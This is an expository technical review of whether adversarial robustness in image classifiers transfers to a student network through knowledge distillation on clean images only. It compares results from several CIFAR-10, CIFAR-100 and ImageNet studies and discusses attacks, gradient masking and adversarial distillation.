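# Robustness transfer through distillation on clean inputs alone

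## The question and the terms it uses

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually used for compression, where a small student learns to give the same labels as a large teacher but needs much less computation to run. An adversarially robust image classifier keeps giving the right answer after somebody has altered the image slightly to fool it, which an ordinary classifier almost never does. Adversarial training is the most dependable way to make a network robust, but it is slow. A possible shortcut is to have a robust teacher label ordinary, unaltered images, train a student to copy those labels, and see whether the student turns out robust too.

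Published results range from almost no transfer of robustness to nearly complete transfer. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained a student that classified 40.13% of test images correctly under attack, against 44.46% for its teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reported 0.52% for the student and 42.48% for the teacher. Both teams used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to the same amount. Their networks, training settings and attacks differed, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

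### Attacks, and what they measure

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a model misclassifies it. In a well-known picture, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after faint noise is added, though the image still looks like the same panda. The noise came from the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In this method, the attacker computes how the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong its output is) changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

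Researchers define a "small" perturbation by fixing a radius, ε, and a norm in which to measure it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the radius is the most that any single pixel value may change. At ε = 8/255, the setting of both opening results, each value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move up or down by at most 8. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, and the attacker may change all of them at once. The set of images the attacker can reach is called the ε-ball around the original. Some experiments instead use the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole perturbation, so radii in the two norms are not comparable.

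A model is robust at an image if its answer is right everywhere in the ball. Trying every point is impossible and an exact check is NP-hard, as Melis and colleagues note, so most studies use an attack to search the ball and count the images where the model fails. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under a named attack at a named radius. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no perturbation. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. With ten classes, it can fall far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the attacker knows the right answer when choosing the perturbation.

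Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It starts at the image, or at a random point in the ball, and repeats one small move:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct class and η the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and Π projects the result back into the ball if a step leaves it. A 20-step PGD attack applies this update 20 times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is in effect the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

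That argument assumes that the gradients are informative, which is not always true. Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because the model's gradients are useless to the attacker, even though its predictions are as unstable as before. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a simple way to produce it, which is to multiply a classifier's logits (its raw class scores) by a large constant. This changes neither the classifier's decisions nor its adversarial examples. But the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, now puts almost all its weight on one class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the model wrongly appears robust.

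*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) ranks gradient masking among the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later breaks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list symptoms such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without access to the weights beating one with access, or random sampling finding adversarial examples where the gradient search found none. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, so if it does not, the search has failed.

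AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's remedy, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that reduce the step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it serves as a check on gradient masking. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein offer the set as a minimal test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular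 benchmark.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small, where the worst case ranges over the ball around each image. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues:

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss, and in the outer minimization, a defender adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. The inner problem can't be solved exactly, so each training step runs a few steps of PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images as though they were ordinary data. Because the update changes the network, the next training step needs new perturbations.

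Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence. "Empirical" means that the support comes from failed attacks, not from a proof. The protection is partial, since both teachers in the opening comparison were adversarially trained and both misclassify more than half of the test images under attack. A "robust teacher" is robust only compared with a network that misclassifies nearly all of them.

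### The distillation loss

A classifier's output holds more than its top answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW: a good network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between them reflects how the network has learned to group things. The teacher's full set of class probabilities makes up its soft labels. A hard label names the single correct class and nothing else. The usual distillation loss combines the two:

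E [ α · t² · KL(Sᵗ(x), Tᵗ(x)) + (1 − α) · CE(S(x), y) ]

S and T are the student's and the teacher's outputs, CE is the cross-entropy with the hard label y, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions that is zero only when they coincide. (Goldblum and colleagues write the student first, Melis and colleagues the teacher. The divergence is not symmetric, so the order affects how the loss penalises a mismatch, though perfect agreement is the minimum either way.)

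The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the loss depends on the teacher's outputs relative to the true labels. The loss uses only the true labels at α = 0, as in ordinary training, and only the teacher's outputs at α = 1. Both of the opening results come from students trained at α = 1.

The temperature t divides the logits before the softmax. Suppose three classes have logits 8, 4 and 0. At t = 1 the probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so the difference between the second class and the third barely affects the loss. At t = 4 they become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the ranking of the wrong answers now affects the student's training. The factor t² keeps the teacher's influence from shrinking as the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues show that for high temperatures the gradient of the soft term with respect to a student logit zᵢ is roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·t²), where vᵢ is the teacher's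 logit and N the number of classes. Distillation at high temperature is therefore close to training the student to match the teacher's logits directly. After training, the student runs at t = 1.

Clean-only distillation trains a student to match a robust teacher on clean inputs, without using any adversarial examples in the student's training. Ordinary flips and crops still count as clean because they aren't chosen to raise the loss. The teacher did train on adversarial examples, so anything the student gains from them has to come through the teacher.

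Adversarial distillation changes only the student's input in the soft term. In the version that Goldblum and colleagues introduced, this term becomes KL(Sᵗ(x + δ), Tᵗ(x)), where δ is a perturbation that PGD finds against the student. The student learns to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's output on the clean one. This trains the student's behaviour inside the perturbation ball directly, but it brings back the inner maximisation and the computation it requires.

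Defensive distillation is a different, older technique that distils an ordinary, non-robust network into another with the same architecture. Its apparent robustness came from gradient masking, and later attacks broke it. Any student that appears robust in a distillation experiment should therefore be tested with an attack that works despite gradient masking.

### Four channels

Outputs are only one of the things that a student can take from a robust teacher without adversarial examples. Researchers have tried four:

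- Outputs. The student matches the teacher's class probabilities on clean images, as in the loss above. This needs no access to the teacher beyond its answers.
- Input gradients. An input gradient is the derivative of a model's loss or output with respect to its input, and it shows how sensitive the model is to small changes. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, add a penalty on the distance between the student's gradient and the teacher's at each clean image.
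- Internal features. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, train the student to reproduce the activations of the teacher's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.
- Rebuilt training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can flip. Their method starts from an unrelated image and adjusts its pixels until a robust network's features for it match those of the original. New networks then train on the resulting robust dataset in the ordinary way, without the teacher.

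### Why the answer matters

The practical interest is in saving computation. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so adversarial training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put the slowdown at between 3 and 30 times, depending on the number of steps. Vaishnavi and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 7 times with a 7-step attack, and point out that the extra computation has to be repeated whenever the architecture changes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still attributes most of its computation to the repeated forward and backward passes.

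If clean-only distillation worked, one robust teacher could be used to train any number of students. Goldblum and colleagues timed the options for MobileNetV2, a small network meant for phones, on a single graphics card. Adversarial training took 41.09 hours, adversarial distillation 41.06 and clean distillation 5.13. Clean distillation therefore saves about 36 hours per student, which would make up for 400 hours spent training the teacher by the twelfth student. These figures somewhat overstate its advantage, because Shafahi and colleagues devised a form of adversarial training that reuses the gradients from the weight update and takes about as much compute as ordinary training. Compared with that method, most of the saving disappears. The saving also matters little if the student's robustness is close to zero.

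The theoretical question is what a student copies from its teacher. Hinton and colleagues propose treating a network's knowledge as the mapping it has learned from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights that implement it. On this view, robustness is a property of the mapping, and a student that copied the whole mapping would inherit it. But distillation on clean inputs compares the two networks only at the training images, of which CIFAR-10 has 50,000, and the loss has no term for the ball of perturbed images around each one. Whether the student's outputs on the training images determine its outputs on the perturbed images around them depends on everything else that shapes the student, such as its architecture, the training procedure and the other training images.

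Shao and colleagues prove that, for a perturbation within the radius, the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's is at most the sum of three terms: the two networks' losses on the clean image, the radius times the difference between their input gradients there, and the amount by which each network's loss departs from a straight line within that radius. Clean-only distillation acts directly on the first term and affects the other two only indirectly, if at all.

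A student may also fail to match its teacher on the training images. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) separates fidelity, how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions, from generalization, how well it predicts unseen data of the same kind. A student can score well on clean test images while agreeing with its teacher less than its accuracy suggests. If low fidelity is why a student is not robust, closer matching on clean images might help. If the student already matches its teacher on every training image but differs from it between those images, closer matching on them cannot help, and the student needs some other information about the teacher.

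## Students trained on a robust teacher's clean outputs

A robust student does not by itself show that the robustness came from the teacher. Distillation might stabilise a network whatever teacher is used, or the attack might have failed to find the student's weaknesses. Distilling from a non-robust teacher is one way to check, and researchers did this several years before the tests with robust teachers.

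### Distillation from an ordinary teacher

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which trains two networks without adversarial examples. They trained the first on ordinary hard labels with its softmax at a high temperature T, and recorded its class probabilities for every training image at T. They then trained a second network of the same architecture on those probabilities, also at T. At test time, the second network ran at temperature 1.

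The experiments used nine-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The attack made large changes to the input values that most affected the output, up to 112 values per image. It was run on 100 test images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. Without distillation, 95.89% of the attempts succeeded on MNIST and 87.89% on CIFAR-10. With distillation at temperature T = 100, the rates fell to 0.45% and 5.11%, and clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

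Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to the soft labels, which they said taught the second network to vary less around each image and so left the attacker with smaller gradients. They measured an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with only 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. But gradient masking also produces tiny gradients.

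*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains the small gradients. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and 482 in a distilled one. The network doesn't divide the logits at test time, so the softmax saturates (nearly all the probability goes to one class) and the gradient rounds to zero, as in Croce and Hein's example. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack then made the distilled network predict the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed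 45 pixels. This comparison somewhat favours the undistilled network, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled ones, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

Their longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that use differences between logits and so avoid the saturated softmax. The attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested, in three norms. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to make the network predict a chosen wrong class was 0.013 without distillation and 0.023 with it (about 3/255 and 6/255). Both are within the 8/255 limit used in later experiments. The study also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example (correlation −0.05).

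Carlini and Wagner also tested the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples against an ordinary network, continuing until that network misclassified them with high confidence, and the distilled network misclassified nearly all of them. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks even when they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

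Papernot and colleagues had noted that, with ideal training, the second network would converge to the first. Since the first network was not robust, a perfect copy would not have been robust either. By the same argument, a student that perfectly copied a robust teacher would inherit its robustness.

Goldblum and colleagues repeated the control before they tried robust teachers. They trained an ordinary ResNet18, a convolutional network with about 11.2 million weights, to 94.75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then distilled it into a second ResNet18 and into MobileNetV2, which has about 2.3 million weights, using only the teacher's outputs (α = 1) at a temperature of 30. The students reached 94.92% and 93.53% clean accuracy, respectively. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the teacher and both students had 0.0% accuracy.

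The zeros also help in interpreting the other 2019 numbers, because these students would have looked robust too if distilling at temperature 30 had been enough to hide the gradients from PGD. There is also less reason to expect masking here than in defensive distillation. Goldblum and colleagues took their adversarial training recipe from Mądry and colleagues, and it uses no temperature, so the teacher's logits have their usual size. The distillation loss divides both networks' logits by the same number, so it does not push the student's logits to grow.

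### Robust teachers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Goldblum and colleagues then replaced the ordinary ResNet18 teacher with an adversarially trained one and kept the rest of the procedure. The students trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) with random crops and flips, and without adversarial examples. The table below gives the main clean-only results at α = 1. The temperature was 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. WideResNet is a much larger convolutional network than ResNet18, with about 46.2 million weights. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the gap between a network's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version.

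| Data | Teacher | Teacher clean / robust (%) | Student | Student clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, ordinary | 94.75 / 0.0 | ResNet18 | 94.92 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, ordinary | 94.75 / 0.0 | MobileNetV2 | 93.53 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54 / 44.46 | ResNet18 | 76.13 / 40.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54 / 44.46 | MobileNetV2 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
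| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41 / 45.75 | MobileNetV2 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92 / 56.61 | MobileNetV2 | 85.6 / 21.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 59.9 / 28.36 | MobileNetV2 | 25.54 / 1.30 |

With the robust ResNet18 as teacher, the students reached 90% and 86% of its robust accuracy. Only the teacher differed from the control, while the loss, student architectures and attack stayed the same. The increase in the students' robust accuracy from 0.0% to around 40% must therefore have come through the teacher's labels on clean images.

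The students were still less robust than networks that were adversarially trained themselves. A MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained adversarially, without a teacher, reached 46.90%. That is almost 9 points above the distilled MobileNetV2 and also above the ResNet18 teacher, which is about five times larger. The ResNet18 was therefore rather weak for a robust model, and its students had less robustness to copy than the students of the WideResNets did.

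The more robust teachers passed on less of their robustness. The TRADES WideResNet was the most robust model in the set, and its student kept 38% of the teacher's robust accuracy. The adversarially trained WideResNet was slightly more robust than the ResNet18, but its student kept only 12%. That student reached 92.49% on clean images, 8 points more than its teacher, so the two networks must have disagreed on at least 8% of the test images. This is odd for a network trained only on its teacher's outputs, and it suggests that the student learned something closer to an ordinary classifier.

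On CIFAR-100 the student did not learn the teacher's behaviour on clean images. Without any attack it classified 25.54% of the test images correctly, fewer than the teacher did under attack. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels a small weight (α = 0.95), clean accuracy rose to 75.94%, well above the teacher's 59.9%, and robust accuracy fell to 0.02%. Neither student reproduced its teacher, so the result is better evidence of how hard the teacher was to copy than of how much robustness an accurate copy would have inherited.

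All of these figures come from one 20-step PGD attack. Goldblum and colleagues also used stronger attacks, including PGD with 1,000 steps and PGD with 100 random restarts, but reported the results only for students trained on adversarial examples. AutoAttack did not exist yet. The 40.13% and 38.21% are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy.

### Smaller radii, and ImageNet

Shao and colleagues reported plain clean-only distillation as a baseline for their own method, which also matches input gradients. On CIFAR-10 they distilled a TRADES WideResNet into MobileNetV2. The teacher had the same clean accuracy as the TRADES teacher in the 2019 experiments, 84.92%, and its robust accuracy was within a tenth of a point of that teacher's. Goldblum and colleagues had used the teacher's outputs alone, but Shao and colleagues weighted the true labels and the teacher's outputs equally. They attacked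 with 20-step PGD at eight radii, from 1/255 to 8/255, and included an undistilled MobileNetV2 for comparison. The table shows robust accuracy at four of these radii.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean (%) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet teacher (TRADES) | 84.92 | 82.36 | 79.35 | 72.28 | 56.68 |
| MobileNetV2, clean-only distillation | 92.56 | 42.74 | 24.63 | 12.55 | 5.97 |
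| MobileNetV2, ordinary training | 91.82 | 7.43 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The distilled student kept about a tenth of the teacher's robust accuracy at 8/255 and about half at 1/255, where the undistilled network had already lost almost all its accuracy. Distillation therefore transferred some robustness, but mainly against small perturbations. Shao and colleagues measured how far each network's input gradient lay from the teacher's on 1,000 test images. The average distance was 4.10 for the undistilled MobileNetV2 and 1.96 for the distilled one, so matching outputs brought the gradients closer even though the loss had no term for matching gradients.

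The failure was clearer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The teacher was a ResNet50 trained adversarially at 4/255, and the student was a ResNet18 distilled at temperature 1 with the same equal weights. Shao and colleagues attacked the models with 40-step PGD on 1,000 test images. At a radius of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value, the teacher scored 59.4%, the student 1.5%, and an undistilled ResNet18 2.0%. The two ResNet18s differed by only five images, so on this evidence the student gained no robustness from its teacher.

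A second ImageNet student supports this reading. Shao and colleagues distilled a ResNet18 from a vision transformer that scored 24.6% at the same radius without adversarial training. The student scored 2.9%, slightly more than the student of the adversarially trained ResNet50.

Shao and colleagues concluded that standard distillation cannot preserve adversarial robustness, but their CIFAR-10 results at small perturbation radii are better than that conclusion suggests. They also gave half the weight to the true labels, which Goldblum and colleagues had already found to reduce the transfer of robustness sharply. Shao's result is therefore good evidence about distillation with the usual mix of true and teacher labels, but weaker evidence about a student that learns from the teacher alone.

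### The latest direct test

The June 2026 experiment by Melis and colleagues avoids several of these complications. The student's loss used only the teacher's soft labels, not the true labels, and the temperature was 1. The attack was AutoAttack, which PGD-specific masking should not defeat. The teacher and student were both CNN7s, networks with seven convolutional and linear layers. The experiment used CIFAR-10 at two perturbation radii, with a separate adversarially trained teacher for each.

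Clean-only distillation was one of four losses in their comparison. The other three all show the student perturbed images:

- Adversarial distillation matches the student's output on the attacked image to the teacher's output on the clean image.
- RSLAD is an existing variant that gives five-sixths of the weight to the attacked image and one-sixth to the clean one.
- The feature variant trains the student on the true labels of attacked images and also pulls its internal features on the attacked image towards the teacher's features on the clean one.

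| Training of the student | 2/255: clean (%) | 2/255: AutoAttack (%) | 8/255: clean (%) | 8/255: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Teacher) | 88.67 | 72.41 | 78.95 | 42.48 |
| Clean-only distillation | 89.89 | 30.72 | 81.32 | 0.52 |
| Adversarial distillation | 88.64 | 73.62 | 77.08 | 41.64 |
| RSLAD | 87.88 | 73.32 | 76.47 | 42.38 |
| Feature variant | 89.52 | 73.55 | 78.95 | 37.49 |

Melis and colleagues point out that the clean-only student lost more than 41 points of its teacher's robust accuracy at both radii. Because the teacher was much more robust at the smaller radius, the student kept 42% of its teacher's robust accuracy at 2/255 but only about 1% at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results of Shao and colleagues follow the same pattern, with 24.63% at 2/255 and 5.97% at 8/255, although the networks, attacks and weight on the true labels all differ.

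A lack of capacity cannot explain the failure, because the two networks had the same architecture. With the teacher's own weights, the student would have matched the teacher on every input, clean or perturbed, and the distillation loss would have been zero. Training instead produced weights that gave slightly better clean accuracy than the teacher's and almost no robustness at 8/255. The ResNet18 student of 2019 also shared its teacher's architecture but kept 90% of the teacher's robust accuracy under PGD, so a shared architecture does not determine whether robustness transfers.

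The test comes from a study of certified training, which aims to make networks that a verifier can prove robust, and the study uses clean-only distillation as a baseline. Melis and colleagues ran it with one architecture and one temperature, and they give no figure for a CNN7 trained without a teacher. It is therefore unclear how much of the 30.72% at 2/255 came from the teacher and how much an ordinary CNN7 would have had anyway. Shao and colleagues' undistilled MobileNetV2 reached 1.11% at that radius, which suggests that an ordinary CNN7 would have had little. At 8/255 the distinction matters less, because the total is only 0.52%.

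### Perturbing only the student's input

Adversarial distillation differs from clean-only distillation only in that the student trains on adversarial images, while the teacher still labels clean ones. In the 2026 comparison, this raised robust accuracy from 0.52% to 41.64% at 8/255 and from 30.72% to 73.62% at 2/255. It also worked in the cases where clean-only distillation had done worst in 2019. With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy rose from 21.69% to 50.42%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 1.30% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%, though the adversarial run also put a small weight on the true labels.

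Goldblum and colleagues also ran adversarial distillation with non-robust teachers. Together with their earlier experiments, these runs vary the teacher and the student's input separately. The table gives the robust accuracy of the MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| ResNet18 teacher | Student trains on clean images | Student trains on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.0% robust) | 0.0% | 44.61% |
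| Adversarially trained (44.46% robust) | 38.21% | 50.22% |

Students trained on perturbed images became robust even with ordinary teachers. An ordinary ResNet18 that failed on every attacked image produced a student with 44.61% robust accuracy, and an ordinary WideResNet produced one with 42.51%. These teachers added nothing to robustness, since a MobileNetV2 trained adversarially on hard labels, with no teacher, reached 46.90%. However, their students had clean accuracy about 4 points higher (84.18% and 84.43%, against 80.50%). Replacing the ordinary ResNet18 with the robust one raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points when the student trained on perturbed images and by 38 points when it trained on clean images, where the teacher was the only possible source of robustness.

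A short calculation by Melis and colleagues accounts for much of this. They show that adversarial distillation is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's soft labels in place of the hard ones. The two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on the student, and they give the same gradient with respect to the student's logit for class i:

∂L/∂zᵢ = Pᵢ(student, x + δ) − Pᵢ(teacher, x)

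P is the probability that each network assigns to class i, x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation. Training moves the student's output on the attacked image until it matches the teacher's label for the clean image. In clean-only distillation, the formula is the same except that x replaces x + δ. The gradient is therefore zero once the two networks agree on the clean image, even if the student's prediction at x + δ is wrong.

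The soft labels also give the student a finite target for the gaps between its logits. With hard labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit grows relative to the others, so it never reaches a minimum. A teacher's probabilities set the best gap between the logits of classes i and j at the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. If the teacher gives one class 0.8 and another 0.1, the best gap is ln 8, about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the training objective smoother.

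They also prove a condition under which the student is safe on a given image. The teacher's margin on the clean image is the gap between its logit for the correct class and its highest wrong logit. If each of the student's logits on the attacked image differs from the teacher's corresponding logit on the clean image by less than half that margin, the student still classifies the image correctly, because the correct logit has dropped by less than half the margin and each wrong one has risen by less than half. The condition does not involve the teacher's output on the attacked image, so the teacher only needs to classify the clean image correctly and with some margin, which an ordinary network does well.

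Two experiments suggest that distillation works better when the teacher labels clean images than when it labels attacked ones. When Goldblum and colleagues changed their loss so that the teacher labelled the attacked image, the student's clean and robust accuracy both fell. Melis and colleagues made the same change to their certified training method, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 36.69% to 35.84%. In the same set of experiments, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered it less, to 36.34%. Their method includes a second term that trains for robustness by itself, so this is weaker evidence than the 44.61% student.

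In adversarial distillation, a student can end up more robust than its teacher if the teacher's job is to supply good labels. Goldblum and colleagues distilled the adversarially trained ResNet18 into a fresh ResNet18 and measured 51.21% robust accuracy, almost 7 points above the teacher. Distilling MobileNetV2 into itself gave a smaller gain, from 46.90% to 47.95%.

By the same reasoning, a more robust teacher may not be a better one, and Lee and Chung report that it often isn't. They looked for training images that a given architecture cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 models of each of four architectures, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: two forms of adversarial training, and adversarial distillation from four different teachers. All 60 MobileNetV2 models misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For a 34-layer WideResNet, the number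 was 1,559. A large teacher can therefore be confident about images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly.

Lee and Chung analysed distillation in a simplified two-class model, in which the student is a two-layer network that cannot detect one of the robust features. If the teacher is confident on an image that depends on this feature, the student can match that confidence only by memorising noise particular to that image. This noise eventually outweighs the robust features the student did learn, and the student becomes less robust on new images. If the teacher is unsure and gives each class a probability of one half, the student can match this with an output of zero and does not need to memorise anything. In their experiments on real images, the teacher's uncertainty on these hard images was a strong indicator of how robust its student would become, but the teacher's own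 robustness was not a sufficient guide.

Adversarial distillation took about 41 hours per student and clean distillation about 5, because of the extra attack steps (10 per batch in the timings by Goldblum and colleagues). They also built a faster version of adversarial distillation, which took 5.15 hours, based on the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues. It repeats each batch several times in a row, updates the weights and the perturbation together on every repeat, and cuts the number of epochs in proportion. The MobileNetV2 student of the TRADES WideResNet reached 37.07% robust accuracy this way, against 21.69% with clean distillation from the same teacher in almost the same time. Goldblum and colleagues describe this student as more robust than any MobileNetV2 they had made by clean distillation, but their own results include a cleanly distilled one that reached 38.21%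 with the weaker ResNet18 teacher.

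## Why the measured transfer ranges from most to almost none

Later researchers have read the 2019 experiments by Goldblum and colleagues in opposite ways. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) cites them as evidence that a student can acquire most of its teacher's robustness from clean images. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) cites them for the view that distillation on clean images does not seem to transfer robustness. Both readings have some basis, because the students in those experiments kept from about 5% to 90% of their teachers' robust accuracy.

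The three studies that measured clean-only distillation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used different settings:

| Setting | Goldblum and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | ResNet18 or WideResNet | WideResNet (TRADES) | CNN7 |
| Student | ResNet18 or MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | CNN7 |
| Weight on the teacher's outputs (α) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Temperature | 30 | 1 | 1 |
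| Optimiser | SGD with weight decay | SGD with weight decay | Adam without weight decay |
| Epochs | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Attack | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
| Student's robust accuracy | 5.46% to 40.13% | 5.97% | 0.52% |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are two ways of turning gradients into weight updates, and weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. The last column gives the optimiser and epochs that Melis and colleagues describe for their CIFAR-10 models at this radius. Any two columns differ in at least two rows, so comparing studies cannot by itself identify the cause of the spread. But individual studies have varied some of the rows one at a time, and those experiments narrow the possible causes.

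### True labels

In an appendix, Goldblum and colleagues varied only α and kept the temperature at 30. The teacher was the adversarially trained ResNet18, and the student was MobileNetV2.

| Weight on the teacher's outputs (α) | Robust accuracy (%) | Share of the teacher's robust accuracy kept (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 38.21 | 86 | 76.86 |
| 0.99 | 28.36 | 64 | 82.93 |
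| 0.95 | 9.65 | 22 | 91.58 |
| 0.90 | 7.96 | 18 | 92.34 |
| 0.70 | 7.54 | 17 | 92.33 |
| 0.50 | 2.73 | 6 | 92.14 |

Giving the true labels 1% of the weight lowered the student's robust accuracy by about 10 points, and giving them 5% lowered it by three-quarters. Clean accuracy rose by almost 15 points over the same range. At α = 0.95 and below, the student's clean accuracy was close to an ordinary MobileNetV2's and more than 15 points above its teacher's.

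The effect of mixing is easiest to work out at temperature 1, which Shao and colleagues used. If the divergence takes the teacher's probabilities as its reference, the gradient for the student's logit for class i is:

∂L/∂zᵢ = Pᵢ(student) − [ α · Pᵢ(teacher) + (1 − α) · yᵢ ]

Here yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The student in effect trains on a single blended label, the expression in square brackets. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.3. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the blended label gives "cat" 0.65 and "dog" 0.3. The correct class then always gets at least half of the blended label, so the student trains towards the right answer even on images the teacher gets wrong.

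This probably explains why Shao and colleagues' student reached 92.56% clean accuracy when its teacher had only 84.92%. It may also explain why robustness suffers, since the student has to use patterns that a robust network does not rely on to classify the images that defeat that network. These patterns likely include the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. None of the three studies tested this step directly.

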